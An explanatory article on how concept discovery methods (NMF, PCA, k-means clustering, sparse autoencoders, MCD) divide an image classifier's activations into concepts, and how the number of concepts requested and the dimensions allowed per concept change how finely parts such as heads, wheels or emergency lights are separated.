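# How finely concept discovery methods divide what an image classifier has learned

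## What is a discovered concept, and what does its granularity mean?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. In ImageNet, the dataset behind most research on the subject, the list has 1,000 entries, such as "golden retriever" and "police van". The training images are labeled by category, but parts such as a retriever's head or a van's wheels aren't marked, so the network learns any such intermediate features on its own. Concept discovery methods look for these features after training. They search the network's activations, the numbers each layer produces for an image, for patterns that recur across many images.

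Older explanation methods mostly produce maps of pixel importance, which show where in a picture the evidence for a category lies but not what that evidence is. A bright patch over a dog's face could stand for the head, the fur or the eyes. A discovery method instead outputs a set of concepts, each with its own map and example images. Two methods applied to the same classifier can divide the same image of a dog into quite different concepts.

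### From an image to class scores

Most of this research has used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of its input, so its output is a grid with a list of numbers at each position. ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, shrinks this grid in stages. In the layer listing in *Large Kernel Matters* (2017), a 224 × 224 pixel image becomes a 56 × 56 grid with 256 numbers per position, then 28 × 28 with 512, 14 × 14 with 1,024, and 7 × 7 with 2,048. The list of 2,048 numbers at each of the 49 final positions is a feature vector. One can picture it as an arrow in a space of 2,048 dimensions, called the layer's activation space.

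Two simple steps remain. Global average pooling takes the mean of the 49 feature vectors, and a linear layer multiplies that mean by one weight vector per category. Write φ_p for the feature vector at position p, and w and b for the weight vector and constant of the category "golden retriever". Then

score = w · (mean of all φ_p) + b = (1/49) Σ_p (w · φ_p) + b.

The right-hand form is useful because it expresses the score as a sum of contributions from positions. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) used this sum to draw class activation maps. The method computes w · φ_p at every position, enlarges the small grid of values to the size of the image and lays it over the picture. For the briard, a breed of sheepdog, the map highlighted the head.

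A grid position in such maps does not correspond neatly to its own 32-pixel square. According to the software library released with *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), the region that can affect one final ResNet50 position is 483 pixels across, which is wider than the image. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* found that in practice the influence falls off in a bell shape and fills only a fraction of the theoretical region.

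The original vision transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. It also adds one extra vector, the class token. In every layer, self-attention lets each vector draw on all the others, wherever their patches are in the image. The final layer computes the scores from the class token, so the patch vectors affect them only indirectly. A discovery method can still treat patch vectors as feature vectors, but training has to produce the link between each vector and a place in the image. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) point out in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* that this link tends to emerge. Their own transformer experiments use Swin, a variant with no class token, so the sum above still applies.

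### Concept vectors and heatmaps

In the simplest version, a concept is a direction in activation space, given by a concept vector c with as many entries as a feature vector. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, loosely define a concept vector as one that stands for the activations of the inputs relevant to the concept. The inner product c · φ_p gives the concept's strength at position p. Computing it at all 49 positions and enlarging the result gives a heatmap. Sorting a large collection of images by strength gives a set of top examples, which people mostly rely on to guess what the concept is.

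Papers differ in how they choose example images for a concept, and this affects how large the concept looks. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (ICE), rank images by a concept's average strength over all positions. Vielhaben and colleagues rank by the single strongest position. Averaging ranks pictures higher when the feature fills the frame, so the same concept may be shown with close-ups in one paper and small, distant instances in another. The smooth outlines of a heatmap are also slightly misleading, because they are interpolated from 49 cells, and a retriever's head might occupy only four of them.

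Many methods use a coefficient instead of the inner product. The coefficient is the amount of c needed to rebuild φ_p from the whole set of concept vectors together. If the concept vectors are orthogonal and of length one, the two measures agree. Otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose activation space had only two dimensions, with a fur concept at (1, 0) and a head concept at (0.8, 0.6), which overlap because heads have fur. At a position on the head whose feature vector is exactly (0.8, 0.6), the inner product with the fur vector is 0.8, but the fur coefficient is zero because the head vector alone rebuilds the feature vector. The same fur vector therefore gives a heatmap that covers the whole dog when it shows inner products, but stops at the neck when it shows coefficients.

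### From supplied concepts to discovered ones

The first concept vectors represented concepts that people chose. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An analyst collects examples of a concept, such as 30 pictures of striped things, and some random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary it finds. TCAV then tests whether moving each zebra image's activations slightly in that direction raises the image classifier's zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which it does. Because any random set of pictures also yields a vector, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept only concepts whose scores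 consistently differed from one half.

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought to ask about. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) made this objection in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* and replaced the hand-picked examples with automatic clusters of image segments. For basketball pictures, the most important concept they found was the players' jerseys, which ranked ahead of the ball and which an analyst with a list of obvious concepts could easily have missed. ICE followed in 2020 and dropped the segments, working directly on the feature vectors at grid positions. Concepts discovered automatically come without names. The method's settings also determine whether a concept is "dog" or "dog's head", a choice the analyst makes in TCAV by picking the examples.

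### One factorisation, several methods

The discovery methods look unalike but share a form. Stack the feature vectors from many images into a matrix A, one row per grid position. With 1,000 images and ResNet50's last grid, A has 49,000 rows and 2,048 columns. The method looks for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ UW.

Each of the k rows of W is a concept vector. Each row of U holds the k coefficients for one position, so splitting a column of U by image and reshaping each piece into a 7 × 7 grid gives a heatmap of one concept for each image. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the main methods all minimise the squared error of this approximation and differ only in the restrictions they place on U and W.

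| Method | Restriction on coefficients U | Restriction on concept vectors W | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | a single 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | none | each position belongs to exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | none | orthogonal, length one | concepts can be subtracted as well as added |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | no negative entries | no negative entries | each position is a sum of concepts |
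| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | computed from A by a small network, few non-zero per row | none in the basic form | each position uses a few entries of a dictionary that is often very large |

A good fit alone does not determine the concepts, so the result depends heavily on the restrictions. If we replace the two toy vectors, "head" and "fur", with their sum and difference, any mixture of the old pair is also a mixture of the new pair with adjusted coefficients, so the error stays the same. PCA's restriction permits the new directions, since the sum and difference of two equally long vectors are orthogonal. NMF excludes them because head minus fur is (−0.2, 0.6), which has a negative entry. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) makes the same point about sparse autoencoders, where small changes in training lead to very different dictionaries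 with similar error.

The measured differences in fit are not large either. On the last layer of ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes, Fel and colleagues report a relative error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. PCA provably has the smallest possible error for a given k, so its 0.03 lower error than NMF is a weak reason to prefer its way of dividing the dog into concepts.

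The name "ICE" can refer to different methods. Zhang and colleagues tried k-means, PCA and NMF inside ICE and preferred NMF, and most later papers use "ICE" to mean the NMF version. Vielhaben and colleagues use it for the PCA version, so their "ICE" results are about orthogonal concepts.

### Three senses of granularity

A concept that is active in a photograph of a golden retriever on a lawn can be "fine" or "coarse" in at least three senses.

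The most visible aspect of granularity is size in the image. A concept's heatmap may cover the whole dog or only its head. Vielhaben and colleagues give an example from the golden retriever class. Two methods restricted to orthogonal concepts combined the head and fur into one concept, while their own method, without that restriction, separated them.

How general a concept's meaning is depends on which other pictures activate it. A concept might respond to animals, to dogs, or only to retrievers, and all three could produce the same heatmap on a photograph of a golden retriever. Telling them apart requires pictures of cats and poodles. This is difficult with ICE and many similar methods because they run on images from one category at a time. If every picture in the collection shows a golden retriever, the top examples of an "animal" concept will all be golden retrievers.

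Papers sometimes conflate these two senses. *ConceptScope* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders to look for biases in datasets, compares its concepts with those of an earlier method that clusters regions cut out by a segmentation model. The earlier method yields "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", while the autoencoder yields "commercial airplanes", "military aircraft" and "jets", which *ConceptScope* describes as more granular. These concepts are finer in meaning, but coarser in the image than "airplane tail", because each covers a whole aircraft.

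The last sense of granularity is how much of the activation space a concept takes up, measured in dimensions out of 2,048. A single concept vector takes up one, the minimum. Some methods allow a concept to be a subspace spanned by several directions, and in Vielhaben and colleagues' experiments these subspaces averaged about 44 dimensions, or 2% of the space.

A concept can be fine in one sense and coarse in another. "Eye" is tiny in the image but general in meaning, since it applies to cats and people too, while "golden retriever, whole animal" is large in the image but narrow in meaning. Least intuitively, a concept can occupy very little of activation space and still cover much of the image. In Vielhaben and colleagues' comparison, each PCA concept occupied only one dimension, yet the leading one looked broad in the image, while the rest were barely active. Their 44-dimensional concepts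 looked only "medium broad". They judged breadth by eye, on examples from three categories, so this is rough evidence about how often this happens, but it is enough to show that you can't tell how much of the image a concept covers by counting its dimensions.

### The network, the method and the name

A method can return one concept for the whole dog even when the classifier distinguishes the head from the fur. In the retriever example, the merging came from the method, because all the methods compared read the same layer of the same network and one of them found separate regions of activation space for the head and the fur.

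A method can report "head" and "fur" as separate concepts even if the network does not represent them separately. The last layer adds up w · φ_p over positions, and this sum is the same however the method divides φ_p into concepts, provided the parts add back up to φ_p. The sum therefore cannot show where one concept ends and another begins. Evidence about what the network represents has to come from elsewhere, such as removing a concept and measuring how the predictions change.

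A discovered concept may have no good name. Kim and colleagues describe interpretation as a translation between the space of a network's activations and the space of human concepts, and they don't expect the translation to be perfect. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, complain that a single NMF concept can highlight the body of an electric guitar in one picture and the fretboard in another. Their method starts from names instead. A language model proposes about 25 for each category, an image-and-text model locates them in the pictures, and the factorisation learns only W. Every concept then has a label, but the level of detail depends heavily on which names, such as "pointy ears", the language model lists.

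Even a coherent concept may not have one obvious name. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe sets of image segments in a word. For one set, 19 people named the whole person ("human" or "person") and 8 named only a part ("face" or "head").

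## How does the number of concepts requested split or merge parts?

Most discovery methods need k, the number of concepts to return, before they start. With a small k the method has to merge parts, and with a larger k it can separate them. But k doesn't determine the order in which parts are separated, and small or uncommon parts tend to be separated last.

### How NMF reaches parts

Most convolutional classifiers set negative activations to zero, so the matrix A of feature vectors has no negative entries, as NMF requires. NMF then looks for the coefficients U and concept vectors W that

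minimise ‖A − UW‖², with every entry of U and W at least zero,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Solving for both matrices at once is hard. With one of them fixed, finding the other is a least-squares problem with a restriction on signs, so the algorithm alternates. The standard version starts from random positive numbers and repeats two updates:

U ← U × (AWᵀ) / (UWWᵀ)

W ← W × (UᵀA) / (UᵀUW)

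Here ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and the × and / signs work entry by entry. If the current concepts rebuild too little of the activations, the fraction is above one and the entry grows; if they rebuild too much, it shrinks. No entry can become negative, and the error never rises, but different starting numbers can lead to different solutions. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) alternates in the same way but takes gradient steps and resets negative entries to zero, because it adds a penalty for changing the classifier's predictions.

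A small example shows why adding concepts together, without letting them cancel each other, favours parts. Suppose three activations respond to snout, fur and paws. Positions on a dog's head have the feature vector (1, 1, 0), and an equal number of positions on its legs have (0, 1, 1). If one concept is requested (k = 1), the best concept vector is a multiple of (1, 2, 1), which represents the whole dog.

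With k = 2, PCA (here without its usual subtraction of the mean) keeps the whole-dog vector and adds (1, 0, −1), or "snout minus paws". Half the sum of the two gives the head, and half their difference gives the legs. NMF can't subtract concepts because it allows no negative numbers. Any vector that mixes head and legs has the form (a, a + b, b), so neither a nor b can be negative, and only the head vector itself can rebuild a pure head position. The one exact solution, up to scale, is therefore a head concept and a leg concept, and the whole-dog vector disappears.

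A larger k lets NMF separate snout from paws because head and leg positions contain them in different proportions. If the proportion were the same at every position, one vector would already fit perfectly, and separating them would not improve the fit.

K-means clustering starts with k centres, assigns each feature vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. On the toy data it also finds the head and the legs at k = 2. At a position where both are present, with the vector (1, 2, 1), NMF adds its two concepts together, while k-means must either assign the vector to one of two equally distant centres or use a third cluster for the mixture. Zhang and colleagues add that k-means groups points by distance, so two of its clusters can have nearly the same direction. K-means may therefore need more concepts than NMF for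 the same fit.

### The gymnast, from one factor to four

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, applied NMF to the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, an older image classifier. They used small sets of photographs, each set taken on a single occasion, and ran a new factorisation for each number of concepts, k. In one set, a gymnast performs on a beam. At k = 1, the single concept covers most of her body. At k = 2 her midsection separates from her limbs, at k = 3 her arms separate from her legs, and at k = 4 a concept appears on the beam.

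To score this, Collins and colleagues outlined the parts by hand. They turned each factor's heatmaps into a mask by keeping the pixels in the top quarter of that factor's values across the whole set. A part belongs to a factor if the mask covers more than half of the part's pixels. The score is intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both the mask and the factor's parts, divided by the number in either.

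| k | Parts matched to each factor, with the score in per cent |
|---|---|
| 1 | whole gymnast (43) |
| 2 | torso and waist (35); arms, legs and head (20) |
| 3 | torso and waist (38); arms and head (22); legs (33) |
| 4 | torso and waist (40); torso, arms and head (33); legs (37); background (14) |

These scores are low partly because the heatmaps are coarse. An earlier method built to outline whole objects scored 94 on the same gymnast. The scores are also low because the mask covers about a quarter of the pixels, however small the part is. If the legs filled 5% of the pixels, even a mask that covered them completely could score only about 20.

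Averaged over the photo sets, the match was best at a k between 3 and 5. That range depends as much on how finely the outlines divide the objects as on the network. Collins and colleagues point out that at higher k the factors become finer than the annotation, for instance dividing a leg into ankle and thigh. In motorbike pictures, two factors labeled "wheel" corresponded to the top and the bottom of the wheel. Such a split counts as an error in the score because the annotation outlines only whole wheels.

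### Does this show a hierarchy?

Collins and colleagues infer that the network's features form a hierarchy, in which a cluster for the body contains one for the limbs, which contains arms and legs. In a strict hierarchy, going from k to k + 1 concepts would divide one concept and leave the others unchanged. NMF does not guarantee this. Zhang and colleagues note that it rebalances all its vectors whenever k rises, while PCA only adds one. *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026), which applies NMF to library visits, draws the same contrast.

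Finer pieces can also appear where no hierarchy exists. Suppose feature vectors change evenly along a dog's back, from neck to tail, with no natural break. K-means cuts the back into halves with k = 2 and into thirds with k = 3. The middle third takes some of each half, so the three clusters are not subdivisions of the two.

The published labels contain several breaks of this kind. The gymnast's "arms and head" factor gains the torso when k goes from 3 to 4. For a set of elephants, "back and head" becomes "torso, back and head" at the same step, even though the head and the torso now also have separate factors. For motorbikes, a "person" factor is listed at k = 2 and k = 4 but not at k = 3. Some of these changes may be trivial, since a label changes as soon as the mask's coverage of a part crosses one half. The Statue of Liberty set looks more orderly, because "torch, base and head" at k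 = 2 divides into "torch and head" and "base" at k = 3. But the score for the base rises from 14 to 40 when a background factor is added at k = 4, so an existing factor changed shape.

The experiment is good evidence that the network's activations distinguish arms from legs. It is weaker evidence that the concepts form a tree, because showing that would require comparing the factors from one k to the next.

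### More clusters than parts, and parts that share a cluster

Increasing k doesn't steadily bring the result closer to one concept per part. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) ran k-means on feature vectors from VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, for six kinds of vehicle. They first scaled every vector to length one, which turned out to be essential. They started with as many clusters as the layer has filters, then merged similar ones, which left 176 for cars and 257 for motorbikes. To find out what the clusters detect, they had people label parts densely, with 35 part types for cars.

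Most clusters detected between one and four parts, four being the largest group that Wang and colleagues tried. The parts that shared a cluster usually looked alike. For example, one cluster responded to both side windows and front windows. Most parts also had several clusters, typically for different regions of the part. The same clustering therefore both split and merged parts, based on their appearance rather than on which part of the car they were. Other clusters picked up background, such as sky behind aeroplanes or railway track under trains.

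Wang and colleagues also varied k without the merging step and measured how well the best cluster detected each of seven landmarks on a car. They used average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Landmark | k = 64 | k = 256 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Windshield | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Headlight | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Rear light | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
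| Mean of all seven | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The score for lights roughly doubles as k, the number of concepts requested, increases, but k hardly matters for wheels. The mean over all parts rises slowly, so it hides how much the score for lights depends on k.

### The police van's emergency lights

The same thing happened with emergency lights in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2022), which groups feature vectors that lie in a common subspace. Vielhaben and colleagues asked for five concepts for the category "police van" in each of two networks. In VGG-16, the five were livery, windows, tires, street and buildings. In ResNet50, livery and windows formed one concept, and one of the other four was emergency lights, which ranked second in relevance. Vielhaben and colleagues took this as a hint that the two networks follow different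 strategies.

Their appendix gives evidence against that reading. They varied the number of concepts for VGG-16 from two to seven, and with more than five, emergency lights appeared as a concept for that network too. They had computed the similarities between feature vectors once and changed only the number of clusters, so the number alone explains the new concept, and VGG-16 had represented the lights all along. An analyst who stopped at five would have concluded that only the other network represents emergency lights, which is the kind of conclusion people use these methods to reach.

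### Rules for choosing the number

The rules in use rest on quite different assumptions.

| Rule | Assumption | When it misses a rare part |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed value, such as 10 or 25 | every category has a similar number of parts worth showing | common features use up the places |
| The largest gap in the spectrum | concepts form well-separated groups | the part's activations resemble those of its surroundings |
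| A completeness target | concepts matter as far as they account for the class score | the other concepts reach the target without it |
| The average number of image segments | a typical picture has as many segments as the category has concepts | few pictures contain the part, so it hardly moves the average |

Using a fixed number of concepts is simple and makes methods look comparable, but it doesn't guarantee the same level of detail. Zhang and colleagues used 10 concepts per category in their study with human participants, and showed only the five with the largest weights. In their 2023 comparison, Vielhaben and colleagues ran the segment-clustering method of Ghorbani and colleagues with 25 concepts. When Akash and colleagues gave several NMF methods the same number of concepts as their own method, the NMF concepts highlighted coarser regions.

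The spectrum rule treats feature vectors as points in a network of similarities. The network has a list of numbers called eigenvalues, with one near zero for each group of points that is almost disconnected from the rest, so a large jump after the m-th eigenvalue suggests m groups. For the police van in VGG-16, the largest jump gave only two groups, far too few to show the lights. Parts of one object are rarely almost disconnected, so the rule is biased towards merging them. The silhouette method, which *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) uses when it divides images into segments, has a similar weakness because it favours the number of clusters at which points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one.

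With a completeness target, the analyst adds concepts until together they account for a chosen share of the class's weight vector. Vielhaben and colleagues (2023) set the share at one half, which took an average of 4.8 concepts with their own method, 2.7 with k-means clustering and 146.7 with PCA. The numbers differ mainly because a concept that spans more dimensions covers more of the weight vector.

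The rule also depends on how the network was trained. On average over ten categories, three concepts from the original ResNet50 covered more than thirty did from a version with newer training. With a target of one half, the rule would therefore stop at three or fewer concepts for the original network. When Vielhaben and colleagues requested five concepts from that network for station wagons, they could roughly identify car body, windows, roof, wheels and street. At least some of these would have to merge if only three concepts were allowed.

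Some methods use reconstruction error in a similar way. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024), which studies models that take both images and text, uses 20 concepts because that was roughly the smallest number that halved the error. This error counts every position equally, so a light bar that fills 4 of the 196 positions on a 14 × 14 grid, with activations of ordinary size, contributes about 2% of the total to be explained. A second concept for the van's painted side can easily reduce the error more than one for the light bar. Bhusal and colleagues similarly object that NMF favours directions in which activations vary a lot, whether or not the classifier uses them.

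Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, use a separate segmentation model to cut images into segments, then cluster the segments. In their supplementary material, they set the number of clusters for a category to the average number of segments per image. Repeated parts, such as four wheels, can raise this number even though they belong to one concept, but parts that appear in different images aren't added together, which keeps it down. They then keep only clusters with more than 50 segments, so a part that is segmented once in each of 40 images can't form a concept by itself, however many clusters are requested.

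Another approach is to make many small clusters first and then merge them. Huang, Chen and Rudin (2022) do this in *SegDiscover*, arguing that plain k-means fails when concepts take up regions of very different sizes in activation space. With the final number of clusters fixed at 27, starting from 100 clusters instead of 27 raised the average overlap with labeled regions from 11.2% to 14.8%. Their network was trained without category labels, so the figures may not carry over to classifiers. On street scenes, common things such as roads and buildings were still split into several clusters each, and Huang and colleagues warn that the method may miss concepts that are rare in the data.

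Filtering the clusters afterward can also delete a rare part that the clustering found. Ghorbani and colleagues keep a cluster only if its segments come from more than half of the images, come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber them all, or outnumber the images by more than two to one. Emergency lights visible in a fifth of the images, with one segment in each, fail all three tests. Checking for stability has the same drawback. The library study chose its number of patterns partly by leaving out one year of events at a time and seeing whether the same patterns returned, but a pattern confined to a single year would disappear when that year was left out.

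## Is a concept one direction or several?

The number k sets how many concepts a method returns, but not how many directions in activation space each concept can have. Most of the methods discussed so far give each concept one direction. Others allow several, so one concept can cover variation that a one-direction method has to split among many concepts.

### Four definitions

In their 2023 paper on Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), Vielhaben and colleagues order the existing definitions of a concept from most to least restricted. The middle column gives examples for a layer with three activations.

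| Definition | Example | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | (1, 0, 0) | methods that label individual channels |
| Orthogonal directions | (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | PCA |
| Arbitrary directions | (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | TCAV, k-means, NMF |
| Subspace of several dimensions | every mixture of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | MCD |

Each definition includes the one above it as a special case. Vielhaben and colleagues argue for the loosest because nothing in training forces a network to keep its features at right angles or to give each a single direction. They argue for linear subspaces mainly at the last layer, where only averaging and a weighted sum follow. Allowing subspaces rules out fewer correct answers, but it also lets in more wrong ones, since a subspace with enough dimensions fits any set of vectors.

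### Shirts of many colours

Suppose three activations respond to red, cloth and blue, in that order. A red shirt has the feature vector (1, 1, 0) and a blue shirt has (0, 1, 1). The single direction that best fits both is (1, 2, 1), which weights red and blue equally. It reconstructs three quarters of each vector's squared length, but both shirts get the same coefficient, so the coefficient can't be used to tell them apart by colour.

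A method that represents each concept as one direction can only recover a shirt's colour by adding another concept. NMF replaces the average-shirt concept with separate concepts for red shirts and blue shirts, while PCA keeps it and adds "red minus blue". A subspace method can use the plane that contains the red-shirt and blue-shirt vectors. The length of a feature vector's projection onto that plane shows how strongly "shirt" is present, and the projection's direction gives the colour, whether red, blue or purple.

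These are the same vectors that represented a dog's head and legs in the earlier NMF example. A plane fits one garment in two colours as well as it fits two parts of one animal, so geometry alone can't distinguish the two cases. Whether a subspace gathers variants of one feature or merges separate parts therefore depends on how the method groups feature vectors.

### How MCD finds its subspaces

MCD makes that decision with sparse subspace clustering, as did its 2022 forerunner, SSCCD. The user picks a set of images, often from one category, and the method samples feature vectors from them. It then takes four steps:

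1. Write each feature vector as a weighted sum of the others, φ_i ≈ Σ r_ij φ_j, where r_ii = 0 so that no vector can use itself. A penalty keeps most of the weights at or near zero.
2. Discard outliers, meaning vectors whose weights are unusually large in total (the cutoff is the 75th percentile), and recompute the weights for the rest.
3. Link vectors i and j with strength |r_ij| + |r_ji|, and divide the resulting network into clusters with few links between them.
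4. Run PCA on each cluster and keep its leading directions as the basis of the concept. A rule of thumb from 1971 for estimating the dimension of data sets how many to keep.

The penalty matters because a vector in a plane can be rebuilt from at most two others in that plane, while rebuilding it from vectors elsewhere usually takes more. If the shirts come in many shades, each shade is a mixture of its neighbours, so links run from red through purple to blue. If the images contain only one red and one blue, each red shirt can be rebuilt from another red shirt, and nothing links the two colours. MCD can therefore still split a varied feature if the images lack the intermediate cases. It can also merge a dog's head and legs if enough positions contain some of both.

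For a new image, MCD splits each feature vector into one part per concept plus a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The lengths of a concept's parts across the image form its heatmap.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) object that MCD's clustering step assigns each position to only one subspace. A position where a tire meets the road plausibly contains both features, so its vector would lie in the sum of the two subspaces but in neither one alone. MCD adds concepts together when it analyses a new image, but the clustering has already fixed the concepts by then.

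### The basketball comparison

Vielhaben and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 on the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, looking for five concepts per category. They chose the basketball category for its varied pictures and golden retriever for its uniform ones.

For basketball, SSCCD produced four concepts identifiable as shirts, heads, the ball, and the gym's floor and walls, plus a fifth that was not active on any test image. PCA's concepts were less localised and often incoherent. None corresponded to the ball, and colourful shirts and backgrounds were spread over separate directions, as expected from the toy example. PCA did better on golden retrievers, although it still used two directions for the nose.

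However, the comparison changes several things at once. PCA's concepts are one-dimensional, but they are also orthogonal, and PCA finds them without clustering. Vielhaben and colleagues set the threshold for "active" differently for the two methods. They didn't run NMF, which would have kept the one-dimensional concepts but dropped the orthogonality.

An experiment in their appendix comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of dimensions. They reduced each SSCCD subspace to its first principal direction and redrew the heatmaps. They concluded that one-dimensional concepts can have some value if they are derived from the subspaces this way. This suggests that the clustering accounts for at least part of SSCCD's advantage, though they compared the heatmaps only by eye.

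### The completeness score

The completeness targets described earlier use a score that Vielhaben and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a category with weight vector w, the score is

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

Here w⊥ is the part of w that is orthogonal to every concept. Suppose w = (2, 2, 1), so |w|² = 9. With one concept along (1, 0, 0), w⊥ is (0, 2, 1), whose squared length is 5, so η = 1 − 5/9 ≈ 0.44. Adding a second concept along (0, 1, 0) reduces w⊥ to (0, 0, 1), and η rises to 8/9 ≈ 0.89.

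A single two-dimensional concept spanning both directions also scores 0.89. The score depends only on the total space the concepts cover, not on how that space is divided among them. It also uses only the classifier's weights, so a direction can raise η even if it is barely active in any picture.

The table lists the concept counts quoted earlier, for η = 0.5, along with the size of the concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues measured both at the last layer of a ResNet50 trained with an updated procedure, on ten ImageNet categories that included hummingbird, zebra and container ship. The k-means version forms clusters with k-means, then uses PCA to fit a subspace to each cluster.

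| Method | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept | Total directions (approximate) | Distance between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | 1.19 |
| k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 | 0.83 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 | 1.57 |

The totals are products of the two averages. The last column summarises the angles between pairs of subspaces, where 0 means aligned and 1.57 (a right angle in radians) means orthogonal. All three methods do far better than chance, since 212 random directions out of 2,048 would cover only about a tenth of the squared weight on average.

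### Are fewer, larger concepts simpler?

Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that MCD is more concise than PCA, which needs 30 times as many concepts to reach the same score. But MCD uses more directions in total, some 44% more than PCA's 147 or so. MCD's explanation is therefore shorter only if a person can understand a 44-dimensional concept as a single thing.

They recognise part of this problem. One concept with all 2,048 dimensions would score η = 1 and explain nothing, and k-means, which needs the fewest concepts, produced concepts that looked very broad and hard to tell apart. To rule out such solutions, they also reported the dimensions, the distances and their visual impression of the concepts. But the distances can't show whether a subspace holds one feature or several, and their visual impression is subjective.

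A subspace can contain several finer concepts. When Vielhaben and colleagues raised the number of clusters for the police van in 2022, some existing concepts split into finer ones. In the 2023 police van example at η = 0.5, the most relevant concept still covered both windows and livery.

PCA's high count of 146.7 is also poor evidence that varied features need many directions. If variety were the cause, basketball should have needed more PCA concepts than golden retriever, but it needed 105, while golden retriever needed 142 and airliner 141. These counts don't refute the account of the shirts, because η measures how much of the weight vector the concepts cover, not how varied the pictures are.

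The score also depends on the network. For station wagons, five MCD concepts reached η = 0.89 in the ResNet50 with the original training, 0.49 in the ResNet50 with the newer training, and 0.84 in a Swin transformer. The number of concepts needed for one network is therefore a poor guide to the number needed for another.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, held the number of concepts fixed instead. They gave each method five concepts per category, predicted the class scores as a weighted sum of concept strengths, and compared the resulting probabilities with the classifier's own. On a ResNet50 adapted to about a hundred object categories, the error (0 is perfect, 1 the worst possible) was 0.43 for MCD and 0.63 for the NMF version of ICE. They attribute MCD's lower error to its subspaces, which cover more of the model with the same number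 of concepts. MCD therefore again had more directions as well as a different design. A sparse autoencoder, whose concepts are single directions, had an error of 0.20. Unlike MCD and ICE, it learns its concepts from all categories together, which Kumar and Ahuja think matters because concepts fitted to one category's images rebuild other images badly. So when the number of concepts is equal, extra dimensions help but aren't necessary for a low error.

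### Recent estimates are much smaller than 44

A fairer test of conciseness would count every dimension a method uses. Fel and colleagues do this in *Structuring Sparsity* by measuring description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the activations to a given accuracy. They train a dictionary like a sparse autoencoder's, except that its entries are blocks of directions that switch on together. The bit count covers which blocks are active, the coordinates inside them, the remaining error and the dictionary itself.

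Grouping directions into blocks saves bits mainly by shortening the list of what is active. Naming 2 active blocks out of 100 takes about 12 bits. If each block holds three directions, naming the same 6 directions individually out of 300 takes about 40 bits. Larger blocks also need more coordinates, and at some size these take more bits than the shorter list saves.

Fel and colleagues ran the test on DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. Blocks gave a shorter description than single directions at every dictionary size they tried, and the description was shortest with two to four directions per block. They also measured how many dimensions the blocks used by dividing the total variation in a block by the variation along its strongest direction. The average levelled off at about three, even when each block had room for 16.

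Three is far below MCD's 44, but the two figures are hard to compare. The networks and the rules for counting dimensions differ, though the biggest difference is probably granularity. MCD divides a category into about five concepts, while the block dictionaries had thousands of entries for all images together. A coarse concept such as "windows and livery" would take up more dimensions than a narrow one, and some of MCD's subspaces may well contain several narrow concepts. If so, the typical number of dimensions per concept depends on how coarse one chooses to make the concepts.

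The clearest case for several dimensions comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose early layers contain neurons that detect curves. Each of these neurons, like each sparse autoencoder direction, responds to a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues found one block that stayed active for curves of every orientation. As they rotated a synthetic curve through a full turn, the block's output traced a closed loop, with 89% of its variation in three planes, or six dimensions. This result supports the shirt argument better than the basketball pictures do, because orientation varies continuously and the experimenters controlled it.

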